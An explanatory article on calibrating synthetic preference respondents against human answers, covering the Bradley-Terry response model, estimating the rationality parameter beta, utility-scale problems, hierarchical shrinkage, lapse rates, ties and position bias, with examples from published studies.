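# Calibrating synthetic preference respondents against recorded human answers

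## What a synthetic respondent is and what calibrating it means

A synthetic respondent is a program that answers preference questions in place of a person. Researchers use them mainly to test elicitation methods, which choose questions and infer from the answers what somebody wants. The questions may be about medical policy, consumer goods or a chatbot's replies, and most often ask for a choice between two options. Real people are slow and expensive to question, so researchers often test a new method on synthetic respondents first. Calibration means fitting a synthetic respondent to answers that people have given. Without it, the test measures how well the method works on respondents that answer the way its designer assumes people do.

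A study of organ allocation shows the usual procedure. In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) studied how people weigh six goals of the American heart transplant system, including life years gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and the distance a heart travels. Each question showed two possible sets of results for the whole system and asked which was better. Before the user study, the researchers tested their method and several competitors on 20 simulated users, each defined by six randomly drawn weights. A simulated user's utility for an outcome (a number for how much the user values it) was the weighted sum of the outcome's six scores, and the user always picked the outcome with the higher sum. Each method received only the answers and was scored by the number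 of questions it needed before its estimate came within a set distance of the true weights.

The researchers then made the simulated users fallible. Before a user compared two outcomes, the program added a random amount between −δ and δ to the utility of one of them. If δ is 0.1, the user picks the better outcome three times in four when the true utility gap is 0.05, and always when the gap exceeds 0.1. The new method needed about as many questions as the best competitor when answers were exact, but ended with 30% less error when they were noisy. This was a major reason the researchers chose it for the study with people. They had tried a range of values for δ but had not measured it in anyone, so their choice rested partly on a guess about human error.

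Twenty-six people then answered about 40 questions each, close to the number in simulation. Because a real person's true weights are unknown, Zilberstein and colleagues tested the learned weights on ten extra random questions per participant. The weights predicted 75.8% of the answers, or 80.0% when "too close to call" answers were excluded. The errors could come from wrong weights, careless answers, or people who do not add up six weighted scores at all, and the ten extra questions cannot distinguish between these explanations.

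*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark for programs that learn a behaviour from a teacher's choices between short clips. It gives two reasons for simulating the teacher. Researchers know a simulated teacher's true utilities but have no access to a human's, and a program answers immediately, so they can repeat an experiment many times. Earlier studies in that field had used a teacher who never errs, which Lee and colleagues thought unrealistic. The two learning algorithms they tested did fairly well with correct answers but often did poorly once the teacher could give wrong ones. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* (2026) still explicitly assumes that a decision maker has one true utility function and that no error enters the answers or their recording.

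### Utilities and the response model

A synthetic respondent can be divided into two parts. Its utilities describe what it values and how much, and its response model turns those utilities into the probability of each possible answer. Either part can be wrong while the other is right. In the transplant study, the 26 participants gave life years gained an average weight of 0.37 and distance 0.04, whereas a random draw that treated the six goals alike would give each an average weight of about 0.17. A simulator with weights drawn this way would have the wrong utilities even if its error rate matched that of humans perfectly. If it instead used the participants' own weights but had no noise, its utilities would be right but it would answer far too reliably.

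The most common response model is the Bradley-Terry rule, which is the two-option case of the Boltzmann rule:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(A) − u(B))))

Here u(A) and u(B) are the utilities of the two options, and β is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the respondent picks the option with higher utility. If β is 2 and A's utility is 1 higher than B's, the respondent chooses A about 88% of the time. If A's utility is only 0.1 higher, that drops to about 55%. At β = 0 every answer is random, and as β grows without limit, the respondent's behavior approaches that of the flawless respondent. With more than two options, the probability of choosing one is exp(β × its utility) divided by the sum of the same expression over all the options.

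Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) note in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that the Boltzmann rule is widespread in psychology, economics and AI, and they derive it as follows. Suppose a person settles for options that are, on average, worse than the best one by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice fit that description. The Boltzmann rule is the most random of them and assumes nothing further about the person. A larger ε corresponds to a smaller β. This derivation is a reason to use the rule when one knows little about how people err, but it isn't evidence that they err in this way.

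β and the utilities enter the formula only as a product, so doubling every utility and halving β leaves all the probabilities unchanged. A β of 2 can therefore be interpreted only if the scale of the utilities is known, and researchers who estimate β from recorded choices have to fix that scale first.

Other response models give quite different answers from the same utilities. *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning* (Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues, 2026) represents a user as a point in space, and an option appeals to the user more the closer it lies. The paper lists several existing rules, which differ in how the noise depends on the distance between the two options. It adds one in which the noise grows with the distance from user to option, on the view that people find very dissimilar things hard to compare. Suppose one option is at distance 1 from the user and another is at distance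 3. With the noise settings of both rules at 1, the user chooses the nearer option 99.97% of the time under the ordinary logistic rule and 71% of the time under the new one. An elicitation method that tends to ask about far-apart options will therefore look much better under the logistic rule than under the new one.

### Three families of simulator

The simplest simulators are formulas with a few parameters. Examples are the transplant simulation and the teacher in *B-Pref*, which has β and a few settings for slips, ties, skipped questions and short memory. Calibrating such a simulator means finding the parameter values that make the recorded human answers most probable. Its true utilities are known, as a benchmark requires, but it can make only the kinds of mistakes its author specified.

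A model learned from data has no such short list. Training adjusts a large number of internal values until the model's predictions agree with recorded answers, and the model can pick up any regularities in those records, including biases. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) cite Centaur, a model trained on human choices, as a case where such training improved predictions both for new experiments and for people whose answers were not used in training.

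The third option is a prompted language model, which needs no training on the records. Researchers describe a person in text and have a general-purpose model answer as that person would. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with OpenAI's GPT-4o, giving it each participant's demographic details, a statement of how they wanted AI to behave and a description of their values. When the description draws on a long record of one person's answers, the result is called a digital twin. Calibrating a prompted model means changing the description, training the model further on human answers, or correcting its output afterwards.

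Learned and prompted models have no written-down utilities, so an elicitation method's guess may have to be scored against further answers, as with the 26 transplant participants. This makes simulation less convenient, and its remaining advantage is speed.

"Calibration" also has an older, narrower sense that concerns stated probabilities. A simulator has good probability calibration if, among the questions where it gives option A a 70% chance, about 70% of people choose A. A simulator fitted to human answers may not have this property.

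### The records used for fitting

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists comparisons, rankings, numerical scores, corrections, advice, implicit signals and plain language among the kinds of feedback from which a program can learn what people want. Jeon and colleagues showed that many of these can be treated as choices among options and described by the Boltzmann rule. Even switching off a robot is a choice between stopping it and letting it carry on.

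The records still differ in how much information they contain. A comparison shows only which option a person prefers. A ranking of four options contains six comparisons. A rating adds some information about the strength of a preference, provided that people use the scale in a similar way. Kirk and colleagues built their study on the PRISM dataset, which holds 68,371 ratings by 1,500 people, who scored chatbot replies on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". In the follow-up, 530 of them returned and talked with four models at once. They picked a favourite opening reply, later ranked and rated the four conversations, and stated how much they would pay for each model. The logs also recorded which model each participant wrote to first and how much they wrote.

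These measures did not always agree, even for one person on one occasion. Ratings and stated payments gave the same favourite model 72.3% of the time, but stated preferences matched behaviour in the logs only about 30 to 39% of the time. A synthetic respondent fitted to logs may therefore end up with different utilities than one fitted to ratings of the same conversations, and someone has to decide which preference matters.

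Repeated questions are scarcer, but they show directly how often people contradict themselves, which the other records show poorly. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes one large collection with repeats, Twin-2K-500, a four-wave survey of 2,058 Americans on personality, reasoning, economic choices and prices. Digital twins made from it predicted about 72% of individual answers. That was 88% of the rate at which participants reproduced their own answers, which implies that people agreed with themselves roughly 82% of the time. This rate is the human ceiling, the practical upper limit for a simulator.

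### Three levels of sim-to-real error

Sim-to-real error is the difference between simulated results and results from real people. It arises at three levels. The simulator may predict the wrong choice for a given person on a given question. It may misestimate a population figure, such as the share of people who prefer A or the average effect of a change in wording. It may also rank elicitation methods in the wrong order, placing one above another that works better with real people.

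These can differ widely. Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 people prefer A and 40 prefer B, and that elicitation method X works better on them than method Y.

| Simulator | Single answers matched | Share choosing A (people: 60%) | Better method (people: X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers, shuffled across people afresh for each question | 52% | 60% | neither |
| Leans towards A | 80% | 80% | X |
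| Never inconsistent | 80% | 60% | Y |

Shuffling keeps the total exact but removes the link between people and their answers, so no method can learn about individuals. The simulator that leans towards A gets all 60 of the A-choosers right and half of the others. Its total is off by 20 points, but its errors affect both methods equally and X stays ahead. The consistent simulator makes ten mistakes in each direction, which cancel in the total, and it looks best on the first two columns. But if Y works well with error-free answers and fails with human ones, relying on this simulator leads to choosing the wrong method.

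Wang and colleagues also use the shuffling argument, and they found real cases close to it when they compared Twin-2K-500's digital twins with their human counterparts across 12 behavioural experiments. In an experiment on framing, where the wording of a problem shifts the answers, the effect was similar in people (0.76 standard deviations) and twins (0.94), but the correlation between a person's deviation from the average and their twin's was only 0.003. In an experiment on proportion dominance, the tendency to respond to proportions more than to absolute numbers, the twins' average effect had the opposite sign to people's, yet the individual correlation was the highest of the 12, at a modest 0.26. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) also reports a weak average correlation, 0.20, between twins' answers and those of their human counterparts.

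*Wrong Together* (2026) points out that a simulator can get the difference between two groups right even when its estimate for each group is wrong. If it overstates support for a policy by ten points among both young and old people, its estimate of the gap between them is still correct.

PRISM-X comes closer to ranking methods, since its four models represented different ways of adapting a chatbot to its user. Kirk and colleagues ran two versions of the simulated users. The first read and ranked the participant's real conversations, while the second held its own conversations and ranked those. The first agreed better with individual participants' rankings, scoring 0.22 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, compared with 0.11 for the second. People's own ratings and rankings agreed at 0.57. Both versions gave the four models overall scores that correlated almost perfectly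 with the human ones, but only the second put all four in the human order. The first swapped the top two, which people had separated by a slim margin, so the reversal may mean little.

The clearest numbers on ranking come from web search, where simulators click on results instead of stating preferences. *SimEval-IR* (Zerhoudi, 2026) compared four simulators with real search sessions and used them to rank ten artificial search systems whose correct order was known from relevance judgements. On one collection of sessions, the simulator furthest from real behaviour on every distance measure ranked the systems best, with an agreement of 0.96, while the most lifelike one reached 0.78. On another collection, the most lifelike simulator ranked the systems perfectly. A popular check of realism is to train a classifier to tell simulated sessions from real ones. Over 48 runs, the classifier's result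 had almost no correlation with ranking quality (0.09).

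## Estimating how consistently people choose

A simulator built from a formula needs a value for β, and researchers often just choose one. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, note that earlier work mostly left β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used one rule-of-thumb value for every kind of feedback. According to *RLHF-Blender* (2023), a paper on software for collecting human feedback, such assumptions are especially common in work with simulated feedback. Researchers can instead estimate β from recorded human choices, provided the options' utilities have a known scale.

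### Fitting β to recorded comparisons

Suppose a log contains n comparisons, and the researcher knows the utilities of both options in each. Let dᵢ be the gap between the better and the worse option in question i. Let yᵢ be 1 if the person picked the better option and 0 otherwise. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the probability of picking the better option is

pᵢ(β) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βdᵢ))

If the answers are independent, the probability of the whole log is the product of the probabilities of the single answers. Its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is

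ℓ(β) = Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ(β) + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ(β))]

The maximum-likelihood estimate is the β that makes this sum as large as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives

Σ dᵢyᵢ = Σ dᵢpᵢ(β)

The left side is the utility the person gained compared with always picking the worse option, and the right side is the gain the rule predicts. The estimate is the β that makes the two equal. The second derivative, −Σ dᵢ²pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), is negative for every β, so the log-likelihood has at most one peak, which is easy to find numerically.

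When all the gaps have the same size d, the equation gives β = ln(k/(n − k))/d for a person who picks the better option in k of n questions. For example, if the gap is 1 and the person picks the better option in 73 of 100 questions, β = ln(73/27) = 0.99. The rule then predicts that the same person will pick the better option 88% of the time at a gap of 2 and 99% of the time at a gap of 5.

Further answers can contradict these predictions. If the person answers another 100 questions at a gap of 2 and picks the better option in only 80, the estimate of β from all 200 answers falls to 0.77. That value predicts 68% at the smaller gap, which is too low, and 82% at the larger one, which is too high. No single value of β can reproduce this pattern, but random lapses could, because they limit a person's accuracy however wide the gap is.

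A person who picks the supposedly better option less than half the time gets a negative estimate of β, which usually means that the assumed utilities are wrong. Smaller errors in the utilities are harder to notice because they only lower β, which makes the person look careless. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a method that deliberately uses this effect, adjusting β when a weighted sum of known features may be too simple to represent what somebody wants. An estimated β therefore depends on both how well the utilities fit and how consistent the person is.

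### Why β needs a utility scale

The estimate of β = 0.99 applies only when utilities are scaled so that the gap is 1. If every utility is doubled, the same answers give β = 0.50. Collecting more answers of the same kind cannot separate β from the gap, because the answers depend only on the product of the two.

The problem also arises outside the Bradley-Terry rule. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) derives it for competing players, using a temperature, equal to 1/β, to describe their randomness. Multiplying the rewards and the temperature by the same number leaves the players' behaviour unchanged, so a researcher who assumes the wrong temperature recovers rewards on the wrong scale. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves the same for a model with normally distributed noise, where adding a constant to every utility also changes nothing.

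If one fit produced both β and the utilities, the scale of the utilities doesn't affect the simulated answers. It matters only for scoring. If the score is the distance between estimated and true utilities, the researcher must first put both sets on the same scale.

Combining a β from one study with utilities from another source can mislead, because the effect of β depends on the scale of the utilities. Suppose a researcher takes the β of 0.99 from the example and combines it with utilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. Two such utilities differ by a third on average, and at that gap the simulated person picks the better option 58% of the time. With utilities drawn between 0 and 10, the average gap is 3.3 and the figure is 96%. The same β, measured in a human, therefore produces one respondent who is close to guessing and another who rarely errs. The noise setting δ in the heart transplant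 simulation has the same weakness because it is also an amount of utility.

An error in β also affects the recovered utilities. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) analyzes this for a planner who pays people so that honest answers are their best strategy. The planner first estimates the product of a person's β and weights, then divides by an estimate of β. If the true β is 1 and the estimate is 1.25, every utility gap comes out 20% too small. A planner who adds up several people's utilities would then give that person too little influence, although the order of that person's own options wouldn't change.

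### Ways to fix the scale

The most direct solution is to tell people what to value. In a calibration phase, the researcher gives a participant a known reward, such as a list of points for tiles of different colours, and asks for choices that earn as many points as possible. The researcher then knows all the gaps, so the likelihood above applies unchanged. Ghosal and colleagues used this approach, which they say favours simplicity over practicality because it assumes that a researcher can get somebody to adopt a given reward. Kaufmann and colleagues consider it infeasible for most tasks and list estimating β in practice as an open problem in the field. People may also be more or less consistent about an assigned list of points than about their own views on medical policy.

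Ghosal and colleagues mention an alternative that doesn't require assigning a reward. The researcher lists the rewards a person might have. For each candidate β, the researcher then calculates the likelihood of the answers under each reward and averages these likelihoods over the list. This works because the listed rewards have a fixed scale.

Normalising fixes the scale by convention, for example by setting the worst option to 0 and the best to 1, or by requiring the weights to sum to 1. The resulting β applies only to that convention and that set of options. On the 0-to-1 scale, adding an option twice as far above the worst as the previous best halves all the old gaps and doubles β, even though people choose no more consistently than before. Normalising each person separately also makes weak preferences look like inconsistency, because it stretches the small gaps of someone who barely cares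 which option wins to the full range.

Repeating questions lets a researcher estimate noise even without knowing which option is better. If a person picks one option with probability p each time, two independent answers to the same question agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². For p = 0.73 this is 61%. The 82% self-agreement in the Twin-2K-500 survey would correspond to p = 0.9 if the questions had all been equally hard choices between two options, and the product of β and the utility gap would then be ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.2. Repeats can't separate β from the gap, but the researcher can set β to 1 and measure utility in multiples of the person's own noise. If people remember their first answers, they will agree with themselves too often and the estimate will be too high.

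*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* adds judgements of single chatbot replies to the comparisons. For each reply, fitting the model requires the probability that its utility exceeds each of two fixed thresholds. If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and a reply exceeds them 84% and 50% of the time, its utility must have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The thresholds set a unit for utility, which comparisons alone do not provide. In the paper's simulation, the model with two thresholds recovered both the mean and the standard deviation, while models fitted only to comparisons did not.

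### What a wrong β costs

Ghosal and colleagues ran their experiments on a 10-by-10 grid of tiles in four colours with a goal in one corner. Each reward assigned a number to each colour, normalised so that the squares of the four numbers summed to 1. They used three types of feedback. In a demonstration, the person steers a marker across the grid. In a comparison, the person picks the better of two routes. In an emergency stop, the person watches a robot's planned route and chooses when to stop the robot. The Boltzmann rule describes all three, but a person may well have a different β for each.

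In the simulated version, the program collected five answers under each of four known rewards and used these 20 answers to estimate β. The average error of the estimate was 0.054 for demonstrations, 0.06 for comparisons and 0.048 for emergency stops. A learning program then inferred an unknown reward from five answers, using the estimated β, the true β, or the default value of 1. The researchers scored the inferred reward by regret, which is 0 if acting on it earns as much as acting on the true reward, and 1 if acting on it earns no more than random behaviour.

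With very noisy respondents, the estimated β gave much lower regret than the default and did about as well as the true value. Assuming too high a β raised regret considerably, but assuming one that was too low hardly affected it.

The more consistent a learner assumes a person to be (the higher its β), the more a mistake misleads it. For example, a person might pick the worse of two options whose rewards differ by 1, while the learner is comparing the true reward with a rival that reverses the gap. That one mistake favours the rival by 2.7 to 1 if the learner assumes β = 1, and by 148 to 1 if it assumes β = 5. Ghosal and colleagues prove that after a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. They also prove that if the person never errs, the true reward stays among the best-fitting ones for any assumed β. A learner that assumes too low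 a β is too cautious about good answers, but it doesn't draw wrong conclusions from them.

They therefore advise choosing a β that is too low rather than too high when no good estimate is available. But when they measured the squared distance between the inferred and the true reward instead of regret, too low a β did raise the error. This matters because many tests of elicitation methods, including the transplant simulation, use a distance of this kind.

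A test on synthetic respondents also involves two values of β, one that generates the answers and one that the elicitation method assumes. Ghosal and colleagues ran experiments on a mismatch between the two. If the simulator's β is too high, the test can hide such a mismatch, because a method that assumes nearly flawless answers will get them. The same method would be overconfident with real people.

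Fitting β also helped with some respondents who erred systematically. Ghosal and colleagues simulated a person who both undervalued later rewards and paid too much attention to extreme ones. Regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted β, and 0.05 with a perfect model of the bias, each with an error margin of about 0.1. Fitting did not help with a person who was too optimistic about which outcomes were likely. The best-fitting β for that person varied widely from one reward to another, so a value estimated during calibration did not carry over to the reward of interest.

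β also affects which questions a method should ask. In their simulations demonstrations were more informative when the person was highly consistent, and comparisons when the person was noisy, even though β was the same for both. A person who demonstrates can do almost anything, and if the choice is nearly random, most of it reveals little. A comparison confines the person to two options that the method has selected. In another test the simulated person was very unreliable at demonstrations (β = 0.1) and very reliable at comparisons (β = 10). A method that assumed 1 for both chose the wrong type of question, and this did much of the damage.

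Seven people took part in the user study, and each gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five assigned rewards. The researchers estimated β from four of the rewards and tested it on the fifth, which yielded 35 trials. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by making the marker move six times a second and keep sliding if the participant did nothing. Comparisons had no time limit, and the screen showed how long each route spent on each colour.

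The fitted β worked better than the default for demonstrations (p = 0.02), and by a wider margin when the program chose between the two types of feedback (p = 0.0001). It made no significant difference for comparisons alone (p = 0.34), because participants made few mistakes. Seven people are too few to establish a typical human β, but the study supports the claim that one person can need different values for different tasks, and that ignoring this makes the result worse. Emergency stops were tested only in simulation, and the participants were always pursuing somebody else's reward.

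### Differences between people

Fitting a single pooled β is the simplest option when a log contains answers from many people, but the result may not describe any one of them. Suppose two people each answer 100 questions at a gap of 1. One picks the better option 60 times, which gives β = 0.41, and the other picks it 95 times, which gives β = 2.94. Together they pick it 155 times out of 200, so the pooled β is 1.24.

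The pooled β also doesn't describe the two people's average accuracy on other questions. At a gap of 2, it predicts 92% correct answers, whereas the two individual values imply 69% and almost 100%, or about 85% on average. The less consistent person improves slowly as questions get easier and the more consistent one has hardly any room to improve, so their average accuracy rises more slowly than any single β allows. A pooled β therefore changes with the difficulty of the questions in the log, even if the people stay the same. *PEBS* (2026) describes a similar problem with ratings from 0 to 100. Some people use only part of the scale and others spread their ratings across it, so a model fitted to all the ratings matches an average rater who doesn't exist.

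Fitting one β per person avoids this but requires many answers from each. It fails when someone makes no mistakes. If a person picks the better option in 20 of 20 questions, the probability of each answer keeps rising towards 1 as β grows, so the likelihood has no peak and the estimate is infinite. This happens often in short questionnaires. Someone who is right 88% of the time has a 28% chance of getting ten questions out of ten right, and a simulator using the infinite estimate would never reproduce that person's mistakes.

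A hierarchical model is a compromise between the two. It treats each person's β as a draw from a distribution that describes the group, for example

ln βⱼ ~ Normal(μ, τ²)

where βⱼ is the value for person j, μ is the group's average on the logarithmic scale and τ measures how much people differ. The logarithm keeps β above zero. The estimate for person j then maximises

ℓⱼ(βⱼ) − (ln βⱼ − μ)² / (2τ²)

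The first term is the log-likelihood of that person's own answers. The second is a penalty that grows with the estimate's distance from the group. It pulls extreme estimates back toward the group, an effect statisticians call shrinkage.

With this penalty, the estimate for the flawless person is finite. Suppose the group's typical β is 1, so μ = 0, and τ is 0.5. After 20 correct answers out of 20 at a gap of 1, the estimate is about 2.5, which implies that the person would be right 93% of the time on such questions. After 200 out of 200, it is about 5.0. The group has less influence on the estimate as a person answers more questions. At τ = 0, everyone has the same β, as in the pooled fit, and with a very large τ, the model is equivalent to separate fits.

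The researcher estimates μ and τ from everyone's answers together. If the researcher then treats these estimates as fixed, the method is called empirical Bayes. *PEBS* applies this method to how each rater uses the 0–100 scale rather than to β. The reason for using it is the same in both cases, because a person who gives few answers provides too little information for a separate fit.

When building a population of synthetic respondents, it's better to draw each respondent's β from the fitted group distribution than to use either set of individual estimates. Separate estimates vary more than the people do, because chance adds to the real differences, and shrunken estimates vary less. A simulator meant to imitate particular people can use their shrunken values.

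The scale problem also affects β, because strong preferences and careful answering produce the same pattern of choices. One β per person therefore has a clear meaning only if people's utilities are comparable. *Relatively Rational* (Yamagata, Oberkofler and colleagues, 2024) assumes that everyone shares the same utilities, so ratios between people's β values can be estimated without a calibration phase. If one person picks the better option 73% of the time and another picks it 88% of the time on the same question, the second person's β is twice the first's, regardless of how far apart the two options are in utility. The assumption may be reasonable for a task with an agreed goal, but much less so for political or moral questions, where people disagree about what is better.

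### When consistency depends on the question

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistical problems in training AI systems on human judgements, calls a single β per person restrictive, because the same person may be very reliable on some kinds of prompt and much less so on others. β may also depend on the type of feedback and the stage of training, according to *RLHF-Blender*, and on fatigue, according to Kaufmann and colleagues. A simulated respondent can have a different β for each question, but the researcher then has to decide how β varies.

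Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave each of four simulated teachers an area of expertise. A teacher's β was highest for clips at the centre of that area and declined with distance from it. For some questions every teacher had a low β. The researchers then used an existing learning algorithm to train two simulated bodies from the teachers' comparisons. A walking figure's average score was 259 when the program picked a teacher at random for each question and 890 when it always asked the teacher with the highest β. On a pole-balancing task the average rose from 396 to 756, but the standard deviation across five runs was over 330 in both conditions.

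The comparison shows how much could be gained from knowing who is good at what. It doesn't show that a program can learn this, because the researchers gave the program the β values directly, which they acknowledge would be impossible with people. They also set the areas of expertise by hand, so the size of the gain depends on their choices.

Estimating β as a function of context is harder than estimating it as a single number. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) makes β a weighted sum of context features and estimates the weights together with the utilities. One weight has to be fixed, or the scale problem makes β and the utilities impossible to distinguish. Even then, the joint log-likelihood may have several peaks, so a fitting program can stop at one that isn't the highest.

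A proposal from 2026 sets β separately for every recorded comparison in order to counter cognitive biases. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use a language model as a judge, which estimates how likely it is that the chosen answer reflects a bias. They call this estimate D and set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

where θ is a threshold and k determines how sharply β drops around it. They chose both by trying out values on validation data. On the larger of their two datasets k was 30 and θ was 0.4, so a comparison with D = 0.3 gets a β of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. They then trained a reward model, which learns to score answers from comparisons. A comparison with a β near zero has almost no influence on it. Finally, they used the reward model's scores to train a language model.

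The larger dataset, CogBias, contains about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases, each converted into a pair of one sound answer and one biased answer. Horter and colleagues generated the preferences by marking the biased answer as preferred in three of every four pairs, rather than collecting them from people. The language model gave the sound answer in 42.4% of cases before training, about 1.7% after training with a fixed β, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted β. On the smaller dataset, which has only 21 test questions, it gave the sound answer 49.2% of the time with the adjusted β and 9–10% with a fixed one, but the adjusted β's improvement over the untrained model was not statistically significant.

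The choice of fixed β (0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1) made no difference. The scale problem may explain this, since a reward model can compensate for a different constant by stretching or shrinking its scores. The benefit came from giving sound and biased choices different weights. When β depended only on whether a question was likely to provoke a bias, not on which answer was chosen, the result on the smaller dataset was 9.4%, about the same as with a fixed β. Sound and biased answers to such a question then lost weight equally, so the biased majority still outweighed the sound answers.

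The method also depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. For the 21 biases that the judge detected with more than 85% accuracy, the share of sound answers was over 80 percentage points higher than with a fixed β. For four biases where its accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one percentage point.

This β has a different meaning from the one in the 73-of-100 example. A person who shows the same bias every time is perfectly consistent, yet the formula assigns a low β to those answers. A simulator also can't use the formula to generate answers, because β depends on which answer the person has already given. For example, if a sound answer has D = 0.3, a biased one has D = 0.5, and the sound one scores 2 points higher, the rule gives the sound answer a probability of 87% and the biased one 48%, which add up to 135%. To simulate a biased person, a researcher has to build the bias into the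 utilities or the response model before generating the choice.

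## Adding mistakes, omissions and biases

A respondent with nothing but a β errs mostly on close questions and almost never on easy ones. People also misread questions, press the wrong key or stop paying attention, and then they can get even an easy question wrong. The usual remedy is a lapse rate λ, the share of questions that a person answers at random, however easy they are. If the better option is ahead by a utility gap d, the probability of picking it becomes

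P = (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−βd)) + λ/2

The person follows the Bradley-Terry rule on a share 1 − λ of the questions and guesses on the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so accuracy never exceeds 1 − λ/2.

Suppose the person who picked the better option in 73 of 100 questions at a gap of 1 also picks it in 85 of 100 at a gap of 2. The extended rule reproduces both results with λ = 0.18 and β = 1.27. At a gap of 4, it predicts about 90% correct answers, while the rule without lapses, with β = 0.99, predicts 98%. A simulator without lapses would make only a fifth as many mistakes at that gap.

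Leaving out lapses also distorts the estimate of β. If this person answered only questions at a gap of 4 and the researcher fitted β alone, the estimate would be 0.56 instead of 0.99. The person would seem less consistent on easier questions.

Two hundred answers are too few to measure λ, however. With 80 correct answers at the wider gap instead of 85, the fit gives λ = 0.37 and β = 1.86, and with 88 it gives a λ of almost zero. Chance can easily change the count by that much. A model without lapses and with β = 0.90 also fits nearly as well, predicting 71 and 86 correct answers instead of 73 and 85. The two explanations differ clearly only on easy questions. At a gap of 4, the person with lapses makes about ten mistakes in 100 and the person without them about three. A researcher who wants to estimate λ should therefore include questions with obvious answers.

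### Ties, skips, short memory and position bias

The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* have several other habits. Each clip they judge shows a robot for H steps, and step t earns a reward rₜ. The program produces an answer in four stages:

1. If neither clip's total reward reaches a threshold δ_skip, the teacher skips the question.
2. If the two totals differ by less than a threshold δ_equal, the teacher calls the clips equally good.
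3. Otherwise, the teacher chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule, with Σ γ^(H−t) rₜ as the utility of each clip.
4. With probability ε, the program reverses the choice.

The factor γ represents short memory. At γ = 1 every step counts equally. At γ = 0.9 a step ten before the end counts 35% as much as the last one, and in a 50-step clip the last ten steps carry 65% of the total weight. Only the choice in stage 3 uses these weights. A teacher with both short memory and ties would therefore consider the whole of each clip when deciding whether there is a tie, but would rely mostly on the endings when picking a winner.

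Reversing answers with probability ε has the same effect as a lapse rate of 2ε, because half of all random guesses are right. Lee and colleagues set ε to 0.1, which corresponds to λ = 0.2, close to the 0.18 in the example above.

Lee and colleagues chose this value and the others by hand. They used one flawless teacher and five that each differ from it in one way: β = 1, ε = 0.1, γ = 0.9, a skip threshold above zero, or a tie threshold above zero. Changing one setting at a time shows how each affects a learning algorithm, but none of the six teachers resembles a person who forgets, lapses and is inconsistent all at once. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that a single teacher may not match real behaviour and point out that the settings can be combined.

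Both thresholds rise as the robot improves, because each equals a tenth of its current average reward over the length of a clip. Suppose the robot receives a total reward of 600 in an episode of 1,000 steps. An average 50-step clip is then worth 30, so the threshold is 3. Earlier in training, when the robot received only 40 per episode, the threshold was 0.2. If two clips differed by 1, the teacher would have picked a winner at that earlier stage but would call them equal now. People may also become more demanding as a robot improves, but researchers can detect this in recorded answers only if the robot's performance was recorded too.

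Lee and colleagues rescaled the thresholds because each environment has its own scale of rewards. But they kept β at 1 everywhere, so the inconsistent teacher is more reliable in some environments than in others because of the reward scale, which has nothing to do with how people answer. Later work reuses some of these guesses. *RIME* (2024), a method for learning from unreliable answers, uses the teachers with ties and reversals and keeps the factor of one tenth. AlpacaFarm, which simulates people judging chatbot replies, also adds random label noise.

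On the harder of two walking tasks in the benchmark, the learning algorithms did better with a teacher who skipped questions or declared ties than with a flawless one. This is probably because a forced choice between two nearly equal clips makes a negligible difference look like a real preference. Lee and colleagues also tried to make the algorithms cope better with reversed answers by training on targets of 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, which amounts to assuming a lapse rate of 0.1, but this hardly helped.

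The choice of questions also affects how often each habit matters. When the program asked about pairs whose outcome it was unsure of, the teacher declared more ties than with random pairs, though the robot still learned more. The tie threshold therefore matters more when testing a method that picks uncertain pairs than one that picks pairs at random.

A hard threshold is difficult to fit to recorded answers. If a person calls two clips equal at a gap of 3 and picks a winner at a gap of 2, no value of δ_equal allows both, and the likelihood of the log is zero for every setting. A softer rule avoids this by adding noise to the gap before comparing it with the threshold. With d now standing for u(A) − u(B), which may be negative, and δ for the threshold,

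P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(d − δ)))

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β(d + δ)))

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. With β = 1 and δ = 0.5, the respondent declares a tie 24% of the time when the options are equally good and 11% of the time when one is ahead by 2. As β grows, this rule approaches the hard threshold.

None of the benchmark's teachers favours the clip shown first. People sometimes do, as do language models acting as respondents. A constant b represents this position bias:

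P(first) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β(u₁ − u₂) + b)))

where u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the first and second option. To measure b, the researcher shows the same pair in both orders. Suppose a person picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 60% when it comes second. The logarithms of the odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Half their sum, 0.90, is β times the utility gap, and half their difference, 0.49, is b. Faced with two equally good options, this person would pick the first one 62% of the time.

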